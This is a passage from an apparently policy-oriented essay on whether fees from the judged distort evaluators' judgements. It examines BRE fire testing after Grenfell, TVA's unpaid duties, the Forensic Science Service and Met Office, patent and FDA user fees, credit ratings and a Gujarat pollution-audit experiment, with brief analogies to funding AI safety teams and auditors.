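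One of those photographs showed the white boards clearly. Celotex asked BRE to take it out of the draft report, but BRE left it in. Two of Clark's colleagues then checked the report and didn't notice that the photograph didn't match the list of materials.

The inquiry found no evidence that Clark stood to gain personally. It thought BRE had gradually grown too close to its clients and wanted to help them solve their problems. It concluded that rigour and independence had been "sacrificed in favour of financial sustainability".

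BRE didn't usually distort the measurements themselves. Between 2007 and 2014 it failed at least seven walls containing these two companies' foams, and it didn't change any of those failures to a pass, even when Kingspan mentioned lawyers. Standards slipped in the work around the measurements, such as checking the materials, keeping a distance from the sponsor and describing the wall accurately. Hart and colleagues' model would predict roughly this, because outsiders could see whether BRE had issued a classification but not whether anybody had checked a delivery against a drawing.

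### Warnings that nobody had ordered

BRE's failure to warn the government is harder to blame on customers. The government's guidance relied on a rating called Class 0, which came from small-scale tests of a material's surface. After a fire at Knowsley Heights in 1991, BRE recognised that these tests couldn't show how a whole cladding system would burn. The inquiry found no evidence that BRE had told the department responsible, formally or informally. BRE was still a government agency in 1991 and remained one for another six years.

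In 2001 BRE carried out a large-scale test for the government on a wall with polyethylene-cored aluminium panels, the general type later used on Grenfell Tower. The inquiry calls the results striking. BRE failed to explain clearly to the department that had commissioned the test how the panels had behaved or how dangerous they could be on a tall building. But the department itself neither published the results nor tried to find out how many buildings had such panels.

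After privatisation the department made clear that BRE should not volunteer policy advice and should stick to the services in its contracts. It also paid BRE to investigate real fires, on terms that became especially restrictive after 2012, and it cut short BRE's investigation of the fatal 2009 fire at Lakanal House. This was a bad arrangement for a department with no fire scientists of its own, because it couldn't commission work it didn't know to ask for.

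BRE is still to blame for some of what it wrote under the narrow contracts. Its reports on several major fires missed important causes, and nobody at BRE could tell the inquiry what the lessons of those fires were. In 2015 it produced research on external fire spread that the inquiry considered to have no scientific value. But the weak reports include the one on Knowsley Heights, so BRE's poor investigations, like its silence about small-scale tests, seem to have started before it had to find customers.

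### How much can privatisation explain?

Nobody can compare how BRE ran BS 8414 fire tests before and after privatisation, because the test standard came out in December 2002, five years after BRE was privatised. We don't know whether civil servants running the same tests would have stayed independent of the sponsors.

Bad training is a serious rival explanation. Clark had received no training on independence or impartiality, and his managers had never discussed with him what counted as improper advice. BRE had no mandatory training and left staff to keep their own training records. According to the inquiry, Clark "did not know where to draw the line". Bad training could well explain why a technician would chat to a client about cracked panels. It is a poor explanation for the Celotex report, because people know without training that a list of materials should be complete. As the inquiry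 points out, if Clark had thought he was doing nothing wrong, it is hard to see why he later denied knowing about the boards.

Commercial pressure and poor training aren't entirely separate causes either, because a company that earns fees from sponsors has less reason to train its staff to risk disappointing them. But a short course on impartiality is cheap, and many commercial firms run one, so the need for income didn't force BRE to go without.

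Outside supervision was weak too. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks laboratories against international standards, gets most of its money from fees from the organisations it accredits. It was supposed to watch a live BS 8414 test at least once every four years, but there is no record of it watching any between 2008 and 2015. It did criticise BRE's internal audits, and in 2012 it threatened not to renew BRE's accreditation. In 2021 a UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on BRE's record-keeping and audits. After BRE objected, UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting the assessor, then withdrew that too. He found numerous faults at BRE's next assessment a few months later.

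The inquiry is more definite about the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which sells certificates for building products. It attributes the BBA's failures to a conflict between attracting customers and investigating their claims. The BBA let Kingspan propose wording for the certificate for its K15 insulation, and the first version advised designers working on buildings over 18 metres to consult Kingspan. Local Authority Building Control (LABC) also accepted manufacturers' wording. Its members were all public authorities, but it issued certificates partly to secure long-term business. So this kind of failure doesn't require private ownership, and earning fees may matter more. Ignorance also contributed, since the council officer who assessed K15 for LABC worked in a county with no buildings over 18 metres and had told LABC that he lacked the experience.

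Public funding did not guarantee vigilance either. The department that wrote the fire guidance had no sponsors, yet it ignored warnings for decades. The inquiry blames poor leadership, too few resources, heavy reliance on one relatively junior official and, in later years, ministers' enthusiasm for cutting regulation. Bisby also describes incentives to accommodate cladding, which were already present before 1997.

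Privatisation therefore explains only some of what happened. It gave BRE a reason to keep sponsors happy and turned it from an adviser into a contractor that answered only the questions in its contract. In July 2014, when an industry group proposed to discuss combustible insulation on tall buildings, a senior BRE scientist, Dr Debbie Smith, was alarmed by the threat to BRE's position as the leading adviser. The inquiry took this as a sign that she put BRE's status and commercial interests before public safety. But privatisation can't explain the silence of 1991 or the department's own inaction. The case also doesn't show how large the effect of fees was. Experiments that vary who pays an auditor are better able to measure that.

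BRE's testers brought in fees, unlike an AI developer's evaluation team, so their case is better evidence about independent evaluators whom developers hire than about internal teams. BRE's advice to government, which dwindled when nobody was willing to pay for it, is more relevant to internal teams.

### BRE's answer and the reforms

*The Construction Index*, a trade news site, considerably simplified the inquiry's findings when it read them as describing a body "utterly corrupted by commercialisation". In its reply to the site, BRE welcomed the report, expressed sympathy for the bereaved and promised to work with the government on the new testing regime, but didn't dispute or accept any particular finding. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Building Research Establishment recommendations submissions* (2024) lists a longer response from BRE, which includes proposals for reform and an annex on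 improvements to its guidance, standards, practices and processes.

According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), the government had already banned metal composite panels with unmodified polyethylene cores from the external walls of buildings of any height before the inquiry finished. It had also banned all but the least combustible classes of material from the external walls of buildings over 18 metres. These bans remove much of the reason to sponsor a test like Celotex's, since a pass can't get a banned foam onto a tall building, but they don't change who pays for the tests that manufacturers still need.

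Building control, the job of checking that a building meets the regulations, has changed more. Since October 2023, developers of high-rise homes in England have had to use a public Building Safety Regulator instead of choosing their own inspector. The inquiry also recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do building control on other buildings. The government appointed that panel in 2025, led by Dame Judith Hackitt.

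The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also take over the testing and certification of products, which *The Construction Index* described as a move to state certification. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but refused to let it test or certify products, saying this would create a new conflict of interest. In January 2026 it moved the Building Safety Regulator into a separate public body as a step towards the single regulator. The government's concern about a conflict of interest is reasonable, because a regulator that certified a dangerous product would later have to investigate its own mistake. But its decision leaves testing with laboratories that depend on manufacturers for fees.

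## Do unpaid public duties survive inside a body that must pay its own way?

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) resembles an AI developer with a safety team more closely than BRE does, because it both sells something and does work that nobody buys. TVA is an American government corporation that sells electricity across seven southern states. It also controls floods, keeps the Tennessee River open to shipping and looks after public land. Congress originally paid for all of this. The electricity business has supported itself since 1959, and it has paid for most of the other work since the end of the 1990s.

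### How electricity came to pay its own way

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to improve navigation, control floods, replant forests and develop the region's farms and industry. *Information on Nonpower Programs* (1998), by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes electricity as a secondary benefit of this work. TVA relied on that secondary status to defend itself legally. According to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *History, Status, and Alternatives* (2011), power companies claimed that a federal electricity business was unconstitutional, and TVA argued that its electricity was a "by-product" of navigation and flood control. The Supreme Court upheld TVA in 1936.

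By the end of the Second World War, TVA's sideline in electricity had made it the country's largest supplier. It had run out of room for new dams and wanted to build coal plants, but each plant needed money from Congress. TVA's *The Great Compromise* recounts how Congress refused to fund one in 1948, agreed after that year's elections, and turned down another once the Republicans were back in power. Private utilities then tried to supply Memphis in TVA's place. In 1955 TVA asked for permission to issue its own bonds and repay them from electricity sales.

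Much of the modern argument about revenue appeared in the 1959 hearings on this request. Representative Ben Jensen of Iowa warned that TVA would answer to its bondholders first and the American public second. An official from the auditors' office also feared that bondholders would gain strong control over the power business. TVA's lawyer replied that no board could run a power system if it had to ask Congress for every new plant. Congress allowed TVA to borrow up to $750 million, but made it repay earlier public investment and barred it from selling electricity outside its existing area.

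Congress kept funding the unpaid duties annually for another forty years, and TVA interpreted them broadly. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the 1970s, a senator praised its fertiliser research, its nature classes for children and its removal of more than 20,000 junk cars.

### Duties that changed while Congress was still paying

TVA had developed fertilisers since the 1930s, and they were the speciality of its research centre at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. According to *New directions at TVA with special reference to agricultural research* (1994), public support for the fertiliser programme ended in the 1993 budget year. TVA renamed the centre and moved it into subjects such as waste management and cleaning up polluted sites. It also aligned its farming research with "corporate objectives". These included protecting the streams that feed the Tennessee River, so the research didn't serve only the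 power business.

Electricity sales can't have caused the fertiliser programme to lose its funding, because Congress funded it. The new centre's funding wasn't secure either. Senator Feingold's bill *To phase out Federal funding of the Tennessee Valley Authority* (U.S. Senate, 1995) proposed to end the centre's federal funding along with the rest of TVA's.

TVA also proposed five plans for commercial development at Land Between the Lakes, a 170,000-acre recreation area in Kentucky and Tennessee. The government had forced families off this land in the 1960s and promised to keep it free of commerce. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure hearing *Tennessee Valley Authority's Land Between the Lakes Area* (1997), Representative Ed Whitfield of Kentucky recalled that about 300 people had come to a meeting about the plans. TVA withdrew them.

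TVA was still receiving public money for the area at the time, so it didn't need the income to replace a lost budget. It may have expected to lose that funding soon, or it may have begun to make decisions as a business would.

### The chairman who tried to give the duties away

In January 1997 TVA's chairman, Craven Crowell, proposed that Congress stop funding the agency's unpaid public duties starting in the 1999 budget year, and he did not offer to pay for them from electricity sales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY1999* (1998), an internal task force would recommend which functions to transfer to other agencies and which to eliminate.

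Crowell said he was preparing TVA for a deregulated electricity market. TVA had reason to worry about competition, since its debts had passed $27 billion, largely because of delays and cost overruns in its nuclear programme. TVA's *From the New Deal to a New Century* reports that the agency cut its operating costs by nearly $800 million a year and its workforce by more than half during the 1990s.

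But the duties that earned no revenue cost the power business very little, because Congress provided $106 million for them in 1997, about 2% of TVA's budget. Giving up that money could only help TVA if the duties went too. The managers were ready to give up work that Congress was paying for because it didn't fit the company they wanted to run. This is the best evidence in TVA's history that commercial ambitions can erode a public mandate that earns no revenue.

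Representative Bob Clement of Tennessee, a former TVA director, suspected another motive. He told Crowell that many people thought the board wanted to escape congressional oversight. Crowell answered that he was already in an oversight hearing.

Members of Congress from the region defended the duties. Clement asked why TVA should stay public if it was only going to be a power company. Zach Wamp, also from Tennessee, objected that Crowell hadn't said who would look after the land and water. Members from other regions cared more about who paid for the work than who did it. Vernon Ehlers of Michigan thought that TVA's customers, who already had cheap electricity, should pay for it through their bills. Sherwood Boehlert of New York complained about subsidies too, but insisted that flood control and navigation would continue.

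Congress took away the money but left TVA with most of the duties, an outcome the Congressional Research Service called an unintended consequence of Crowell's proposal.

### What the law protected

The provision that Congress passed in October 1997, in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, requires TVA to fund "essential stewardship activities" from its own income and savings. It defines these as activities that Congress had funded in the 1997 budget year, without listing them. Fertiliser research had lost its support four years earlier, so the definition did not cover it.

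The law sets no minimum budget either. It provides "such sums as are necessary" and lists where TVA may find them, including higher electricity charges, user fees and the suspension of staff bonuses. It does strongly protect the duties in one way, by letting TVA spend the money on them regardless of its agreements with bondholders. That partly answers Jensen's 1959 objection.

Congress cut its funding to $70 million in 1998, $50 million in 1999 and nothing from 2000. In return, TVA received help with its debts. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress let TVA repay federal loans early without a penalty, which would save an estimated $100 million a year for ten years. The White House's *Tennessee Valley Authority Resource Stewardship*, a 2002 assessment, describes the help as a $1.1 billion appropriation to pay off debt, and says many people saw it as compensation for taking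 on the unpaid work.

By either account, TVA received roughly the value of ten more years of the old funding, so it didn't have to choose between its duties and its finances in the first decade, when the temptation to cut would probably have been strongest. But the duties have no end date, so electricity customers have to pay for them after the savings run out.

### Which duties survived

The White House assessment rated the river programme "Effective" and credited it with preventing an average of $190 million a year in flood damage and saving shippers more than $400 million. The budget summary *TVA Resource Stewardship*, which uses a lower figure for floods, estimates that TVA spent $83 million a year on the work and produced more than $6 of benefits for every dollar. This ratio is rough, because the assessors thought TVA's goals for shipping savings and flood storage needed more work. The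 $83 million can't be compared directly with the earlier $106 million, which also paid for Land Between the Lakes and the research centre.

TVA had a business reason to look after the river, because many of its dams both hold back floods and generate electricity. Its internal studies found that managing the river was worth more to its power customers than it cost. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the paid and unpaid tasks were complementary.

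Land Between the Lakes survived as public land by leaving TVA. The 1999 budget agreement gave it no money, and that October the government transferred it to the Forest Service. TVA's accounts alone would make it look as if the duty had disappeared.

Helping customers use less electricity is a much harder duty for a power company, because success reduces its sales. TVA was a national leader in energy conservation in the 1970s and 1980s. But GAO (1982) observed that Congress had given TVA's board final authority over energy planning and budgets, so the conservation programme's future depended heavily on the board. In 2011 TVA told its inspector general that reducing demand would cost more than building new capacity with borrowed money, and would lower its revenue. It still planned to save about 6,000 gigawatt-hours by the end of 2015.

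In 2018 TVA decided to end nearly all its rebates for customers who made their homes more energy-efficient (Ridder, 2018, *TVA eliminating energy efficiency rebates*). It moved the money to programmes for low-income families in Nashville and Memphis. Stephen Smith of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, accused TVA of abandoning its commitment to efficiency. The decision fits the theory that organisations neglect unpaid work that competes with sales, but doesn't prove it. Poor families often can't afford to insulate a house even with a rebate, so a public-spirited manager might have made the same choice.

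The favourable assessments of TVA's stewardship also covered only rivers and land. In December 2008 a dike failed at its Kingston coal plant, spilling about 5.4 million cubic yards of ash over some 300 acres. A self-financing body can run its separate public programmes well and still manage the hazards of its own business badly.

### Freedom from the yearly vote

Before 1959, a change of majority in Congress could stop a TVA power plant. Self-financing protected the power program from that danger, and in its own history TVA credits the 1959 deal with turning it from a "perennial political football" into a permanent institution. The unpaid duties remained exposed to votes in Congress until the end of the century. In 1998 the House voted to give them nothing for the following year, while the Senate voted for $70 million.

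Politicians could still threaten TVA with privatisation. Clement's question about it returned in the 2010s, when the Obama administration, worried mainly about TVA's debt, considered selling all or part of it. Lazard, an investment bank, advised against a sale, partly because it might damage the unpaid work. *If It Ain't Broke, Don't Fix It!*, a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, made the same case at greater length, arguing that new owners would separate the dams from the care of the river and land. TVA's unpaid duties had become one of the better arguments for keeping it publicly owned, as Clement had suggested they would.

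The president also appoints TVA's directors. Truthdig's *The Nation's Largest Public Utility Is Going Back to Coal* reports that President Trump dismissed three of them and chose four new ones. In February 2026 the board voted unanimously to stop prioritizing renewable energy and to keep two coal plants open past their planned closure. Electricity revenue had freed TVA from annual budget votes, but it couldn't stop the board from reversing TVA's policies.

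### Two British trading funds

Britain has tried a similar approach with trading funds, government bodies that keep what they earn and pay their costs from it. The Forensic Science Service and the Met Office both became trading funds in the 1990s, with very different results.

The Forensic Science Service examined evidence for police forces in England and Wales, and began charging them in 1991. It also did research and set up the national DNA database in 1995. It became a trading fund in 1999 and a government-owned company in 2005. In December 2010, when the company was losing about £2 million a month, the government announced that it would close it. The laboratories shut in March 2012.

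The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee investigated the closure in 2011. It attributed the losses mainly to a shrinking market, as police forces did more of the work themselves, and to a purchasing system that drove down prices. It criticised the government for giving too little thought to research before deciding. The Home Office hadn't consulted its own chief scientific adviser.

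Police forces bought tests for particular cases, and none had much reason to pay for a technique that every force could use ten years later. While the service earned enough, its fees could support research that its customers hadn't ordered. When the fees fell short, the research had no separate budget. So the unpaid work suffered more from the loss of revenue than from managers gradually losing interest in it. In 2019 a House of Lords committee was still calling for a national institute to set priorities for forensic research.

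The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, became a trading fund in 1996. It sells forecasts to businesses, but the public also needs free forecasts and storm warnings. The government therefore arranged for the Met Office to be paid for these public services. It set up the Public Weather Service Customer Group, which represents public bodies that rely on forecasts, to act as a customer on the public's behalf. The group agreed with the Met Office which services it should provide and checked whether it had provided them.

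In 2015 the BBC announced that it would replace the Met Office as its supplier of forecasts, and a private company, MeteoGroup, took over in 2018. The Met Office continued to issue public forecasts and warnings because the government was paying for those separately. This shows that a public duty can survive the loss of a commercial contract when a specific buyer pays for it. It is much weaker evidence about organisations that live mainly on private sales, because the Met Office has always earned most of its income from government.

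### Law, a paying customer or goodwill?

The duties in these three organisations rested on different supports.

| Duty | What required it | Who paid for it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA's flood control and navigation | Laws of 1933 and 1997 | Congress, then mainly electricity customers | Continued, with good marks in 2002 |
| TVA's fertiliser research | A broad legal duty to develop farming | Congress, until 1993 | Lost its funding, and the centre changed subjects |
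| Land Between the Lakes | A federal commitment from the 1960s | Congress | Moved to the Forest Service |
| TVA's efficiency rebates | Mainly the board's own policy | TVA | Almost all ended in 2018 |
| Forensic Science Service's research | Mainly managers' choice | Fees for other work | Lost its home when the service closed |
| Met Office's public forecasts | Mainly agreements with government | Government, through a customer group | Continued after the BBC contract ended |

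Legal duties helped only when they were specific or had determined supporters. The same 1933 law covered farming and floods, but TVA's fertiliser programme lost its funding while its flood control continued. A town below a dam notices at once if nobody is managing the water, while the benefits of fertiliser research are spread thinly over many farmers, who may never know which laboratory produced them.

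A named payer protected the Met Office's forecasts well, but did not protect TVA's fertiliser research once the payer lost interest. TVA's river work after 1997 was probably the best protected, as it was required by law, had a large source of income and was useful to the power business. It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed, because all three applied to the same programme.

Unpaid duties that depended on managers' goodwill fared worst, although two cases are too few to establish a rule. Managers supported conservation and forensic research for years without a customer demanding either, but their support was easier to withdraw than a law or a contract, and it gave no protection once the organisation had failed.

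Most AI safety work is closer to forensic research than to flood control, since its benefits are spread widely and few people would notice within a month if it stopped. TVA was also protected from competition in a way that no AI developer is. The 1959 law kept it from selling electricity outside its area, but other rules make it hard for rivals to sell inside, so it could add the cost of flood control to electricity bills without losing many customers. An AI developer that raised its prices to pay for safety research would have to compete with developers that hadn't.

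## Do fees measurably change the judgements of those who live on them?

The histories of BRE and TVA can't show how much difference money made, because nobody can rerun them with different funding. Researchers have come closer to an answer by studying offices that make thousands of similar decisions, some of which bring in more money than others. They have data on American patents and drug approvals, on credit ratings, and on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they ran an experiment.

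### A patent office that lives on successful applicants

The US Patent Office decides whether inventions are new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent. Before 1991, user fees covered about half of its costs and taxpayers covered the rest. Congress then raised the fees by about 70% and withdrew nearly all the tax money.

Most of the patent office's income comes from applicants who succeed. *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) gives the figures for 2011. The office spent about $3,600 on examining an average application but charged a large company only $1,090, so it lost about $2,500 on each one it refused. A company that won its patent paid another $1,510 when the office issued it, and then $980, $2,480 and $4,110 over the next twelve years to keep it in force. If the owner renewed every time, the surplus from one patent covered the losses on two refusals.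 Small firms, non-profits and independent inventors paid half of each fee.

These prices make some patents worth more to the office than others. Owners paid the first renewal fee on about 94% of semiconductor patents but only 62% of patents on amusement devices. To raise another $6,800, the office would need to grant one extra patent in a field where owners paid each renewal fee 90% of the time, or nine in a field where they paid 10% of the time. A manager who needs money and dislikes granting bad patents would therefore relax the office's standards in the field with the higher renewal rate. For the same reason, she would favour large companies over small ones.

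Frakes and Wasserman used freedom of information requests to get records of how the office handled ordinary patent applications from 1983 to 2010, and sorted them into 37 technology groups. Over the whole period the office granted about 70% of the applications it closed. They compared how this rate changed after 1991 in one group with how it changed in another, a method called difference-in-differences. They did this because the quality of applications also changes over time, which could also have changed the overall rate.

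For example, suppose large companies' success rate rose from 70% to 72% after the reform, while small applicants' rate fell from 66% to 62%. Large companies gained two percentage points and small applicants lost four, so the estimated effect would be six points. A general decline in application quality would lower both rates and cancel out. Any permanent advantage of large companies, such as better lawyers, would also cancel out. The method assumes that the two groups' success rates would have moved in parallel if Congress had not changed the funding.

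The actual gap in grant rates between large and small applicants widened by 6.4 percentage points, about 9% of the average grant rate. When one technology's renewal rate was ten points higher than another's, its grant rate also rose by 5.9 points more. The grant rate rose about 6.8 points more in the quarter of technologies with the highest renewal rates than in the quarter with the lowest.

Frakes and Wasserman checked many other explanations. Neither gap was already widening before 1991. The results held when they dropped each technology in turn, or excluded fields such as software where courts had recently allowed more kinds of patent. Large companies' applications rose faster than small applicants', so large companies hadn't become choosier about what they submitted. The bias towards high-renewal fields was also stronger among large companies within those fields, which is hard to explain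 by a change in one industry or in large companies generally.

The timing is less convincing, because the gaps opened several years after the reform, which leaves more room for other causes. Frakes and Wasserman think that the office had enough money at first because the largest renewal fee, due after about twelve years, began to come in between 1992 and 1995. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. Their method also measures only whether some applicants gained more than others, so it can't show how many extra patents the office granted in total or which of them were invalid.

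### When the office ran short of money

The economist William Niskanen argued that officials always want larger budgets, because larger budgets bring them pay, prestige and power. If he was right, the Patent Office should have favoured lucrative patents every year. A public-spirited manager would have favoured them only when fees didn't cover the cost of the work.

To test this, Frakes and Wasserman scored the office's finances for each year by dividing the expected fees from existing patents by the net cost of examining all the waiting applications. A lower score means a poorer office, and the average was 0.40. Their estimates imply that the reform had the following effects at different scores.

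| Effect of the reform on grant rates | Weak finances (0.3) | Average finances (0.4) | Strong finances (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra advantage of large over small applicants | 9.7 points | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Extra advantage from a renewal rate ten points higher | 8.3 points | 5.4 points | 2.5 points |

The bias nearly disappeared for large companies when the office was well funded, and was several times larger when the office was short of money. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that the office's managers cared about their mission but compromised it when they couldn't afford to pursue it.

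The bias also depended on whether the office could keep what it earned. From the early 1990s until 2003, Congress regularly diverted some of the office's fees to other government programmes. This made the office poorer, which should have made the bias worse, but it also meant that an extra patent might earn the office nothing. The second effect seems to have been stronger. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the reform gave large applicants an extra advantage of about 3 points in years when Congress diverted fees and about 12 points in other years.

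The office's finances were also weak in many of the years after Congress stopped taking the fees, so the two explanations are hard to separate. When Frakes and Wasserman put both into the same calculation, the shortage of money still had a clear effect on the gap between large and small applicants, but its effect on high-renewal technologies could no longer be distinguished from zero. Only the first of these two tests therefore gives good evidence that scarcity causes bias.

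Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *The Failed Promise of User Fees*, followed this up by asking what the patent office does when its unavoidable costs exceed its income. They report that it closed the gap by favouring some technologies over others, granting their patents more often, processing their applications faster, or both. An office's money troubles can therefore harm applicants who still get their patents, by making them wait longer.

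### Rushed examiners and the power to set prices

Patent examiners earn salaries and get no share of the fees, so it isn't obvious how the office's finances would affect their decisions. Managers may have encouraged them to grant certain kinds of patent, though some scholars doubt that managers can control thousands of examiners who work largely on their own. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the prospect of losing overtime when money was short may have influenced examiners instead, but they didn't determine which explanation was right.

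The office also grants bad patents for reasons that have little to do with the fees. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), a policy brief based on Frakes and Wasserman's work, says that examiners spend an average of only 19 hours on each application. An examiner who can't find a reason to refuse a patent in that time has to grant it. Examiners get less time as they are promoted, and they search less thoroughly and grant more patents. If all examiners had as much time as the least experienced, the office would grant about 20% fewer patents (about 40,000 a year). This effect is larger than either gap in the 2013 study, although the figures measure different things.

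Repeat applications give the US patent office another reason to grant patents. Applicants can keep resubmitting a rejected application, so a refusal may only bring the same work back. About 550,000 applications were waiting for review when the brief came out. As the backlog grew, the office granted more patents in fields where applicants often resubmit. A tax-funded office with too few examiners would have the same incentive.

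de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2024), in *Framework for Analysis of U.S. Patent Fee Structure Options*, argue that nobody needs to worry about the fee bias any more. Congress has since let the office set its own fees, so it can raise prices when it runs short instead of granting more patents. It also keeps a reserve. They add that late fees are good for inventors, who can wait until they know whether an invention is worth anything before paying most of the bill. The Patent Office paid for their report, though they wrote it independently.

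Their argument is sensible but untested. Frakes and Wasserman had already objected that changing fees can take years, while a shortage may need a solution within months. The office also didn't use its new power to remove the incentive. In *Promoting the Useful Arts*, her 2019 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Wasserman said that in 2016 the office still charged large companies $1,600 for an examination that cost about $4,200. Data from after the change could settle the matter, but the records in the 2013 study end in 2010.

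### Drug reviewers who had to meet a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold in the United States, has also charged applicants fees since 1992. By the agency's figures, fees paid for nearly half of its budget by the mid-2020s, and about two thirds of its work on human drugs. If fees always corrupted judgement, we would expect the FDA to be at least as biased as the Patent Office.

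But a drug company pays for the review whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Wasserman makes this contrast herself, noting that the agency receives no extra fee for an approval. That slightly overstates the difference, because companies also pay a yearly fee for drugs already on the market. However, the law sets roughly how much the agency should collect in total and divides most of it among those drugs, so one more approval slightly lowers the fee per drug and leaves the FDA's revenue about the same.

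Drug companies pay the FDA fees in return for faster reviews. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates targets with the industry. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes the FDA's promise to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for urgent ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, partly because the agency used the new money to hire more reviewers, which is a benefit of fees. But the fees also gave the agency a strong reason to finish on time, because its reviewers' jobs depended on the next renewal.

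*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after the fees began, FDA approvals bunched in the weeks just before review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those the agency approved in the two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and about 4.4 times the odds of later receiving its most serious warning label.

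These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. So few drugs are withdrawn that the true figure for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. The FDA replied that the data contained errors and that it found no significant link after correcting them. Deadline approvals may also include more doubtful cases, since reviewers can finish the easy ones early. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

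Comparisons of all drugs before and after 1992 are more reassuring. GAO reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn 3.10% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. This very small increase could easily be chance. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took away no more than 56,000.

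Both sets of findings can be right. Deadlines could make some decisions worse while extra reviewers made others better, leaving the average almost unchanged. The benefits of speed could also outweigh the harm from a few hasty approvals. The FDA's critics have better evidence about the effects of deadlines than about the effects of fees, because a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines would have the same reason to rush. An agency also meets the target it promised the industry by deciding on time, whether it approves the drug or refuses it.

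The fees probably did more obvious damage to work they didn't cover. For the first ten years, the law let the FDA spend them on reviewing new drugs but not on watching for harm from drugs already in use. It also required the agency to maintain its tax-funded spending on reviews, so other programmes had to compete for the rest of the tax money. GAO found that those programmes' share of the agency's resources fell. In 2002, Congress began to let the FDA spend fees on monitoring approved drugs. This problem can arise without biased reviewers, and it resembles the decline of BRE's unpaid advice to government.

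### Who pays for a credit rating

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually wants a credit rating, an agency's opinion of how likely the company is to repay. Investors used to pay for these opinions by subscribing to the agencies' publications. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard and Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. For a few years, then, companies paid Moody's while investors paid Standard and Poor's for ratings of the same corporate bonds.

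Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, measured the effect of switching from charging investors to charging bond issuers. They compared Moody's and Standard and Poor's ratings of the same bonds during the 1970s, so that differences between borrowers couldn't explain the result. While investors were still paying Standard and Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's, which already charged issuers. After Standard and Poor's started charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

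A rise in ratings alone wouldn't prove that the fees caused bias. Investors may prefer pessimistic ratings, in which case the old ratings could have been too low. Companies that pay for a rating may also be more willing to share information, which gives analysts less reason to assume the worst. But Jiang and colleagues found that ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, that is, for issuers likely to pay larger fees and for lower-quality bonds. Better information might explain the rise for lower-quality bonds, but it doesn't easily explain the rise for issuers likely to pay larger fees.

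The study still rests on one switch by one company, in a decade with a deep recession and new rules that made ratings more important. Those events affected Moody's as well, but perhaps not to the same degree. We also can't tell from a comparison with Moody's which agency was right, since Moody's was already charging issuers and may have been too generous itself.

Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that when a third agency, Fitch, won more of the market, Moody's and Standard and Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Emerson's definition of power would lead us to expect this, since an issuer that can turn to another agency has more power over the first. Competition made ratings worse in this market because the issuers choosing the agency weren't the ones relying on its opinion.

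### Changing how auditors were paid in Gujarat

All of these researchers had to rely on changes that somebody else had introduced for other reasons. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) themselves changed how auditors were paid. Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have private firms audit their emissions every year. The factory normally chose and paid the auditor.

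The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. They also picked the auditor for each of these factories at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed rate, high enough to cover a proper audit. Other engineers revisited some factories and repeated the measurements without warning the auditor. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

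Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. They presumably expected the regulator to act on the reports now that it could trust them.

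Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they told the truth more often when the central fund paid them. The difference therefore can't be explained simply by the researchers having found more honest auditors. It would be hard to get better evidence that the payment arrangements changed the auditors' judgement.

However, the experiment changed several things at once. An auditor in the new system had no client to please, could afford to visit the factory, and knew that somebody might check the readings. Any one of these might explain most of the effect. Factories had often been paying less than an honest audit would cost, so auditors may have skipped the readings because the fee didn't cover them. The experiment therefore shows that the whole package worked, but not that paying from a common fund would work without the checks. The same uncertainty applies to proposals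 to pay AI auditors from a common pool.

### Which decision brings in the money?

Auditors in both arms of the Gujarat experiment depended on fees, as do reviewers at the FDA, but the fees rewarded different decisions. A Gujarat factory bought a passing grade, a bond issuer could hope to buy a higher rating, and a patent applicant paid most of the fees only after the patent was granted. Drug companies pay for a prompt decision, and the clearest change at the FDA was that decisions came sooner and clustered before the deadline. Predicting the effect of a fee therefore means asking what would have to happen for the organisation to earn more from it.

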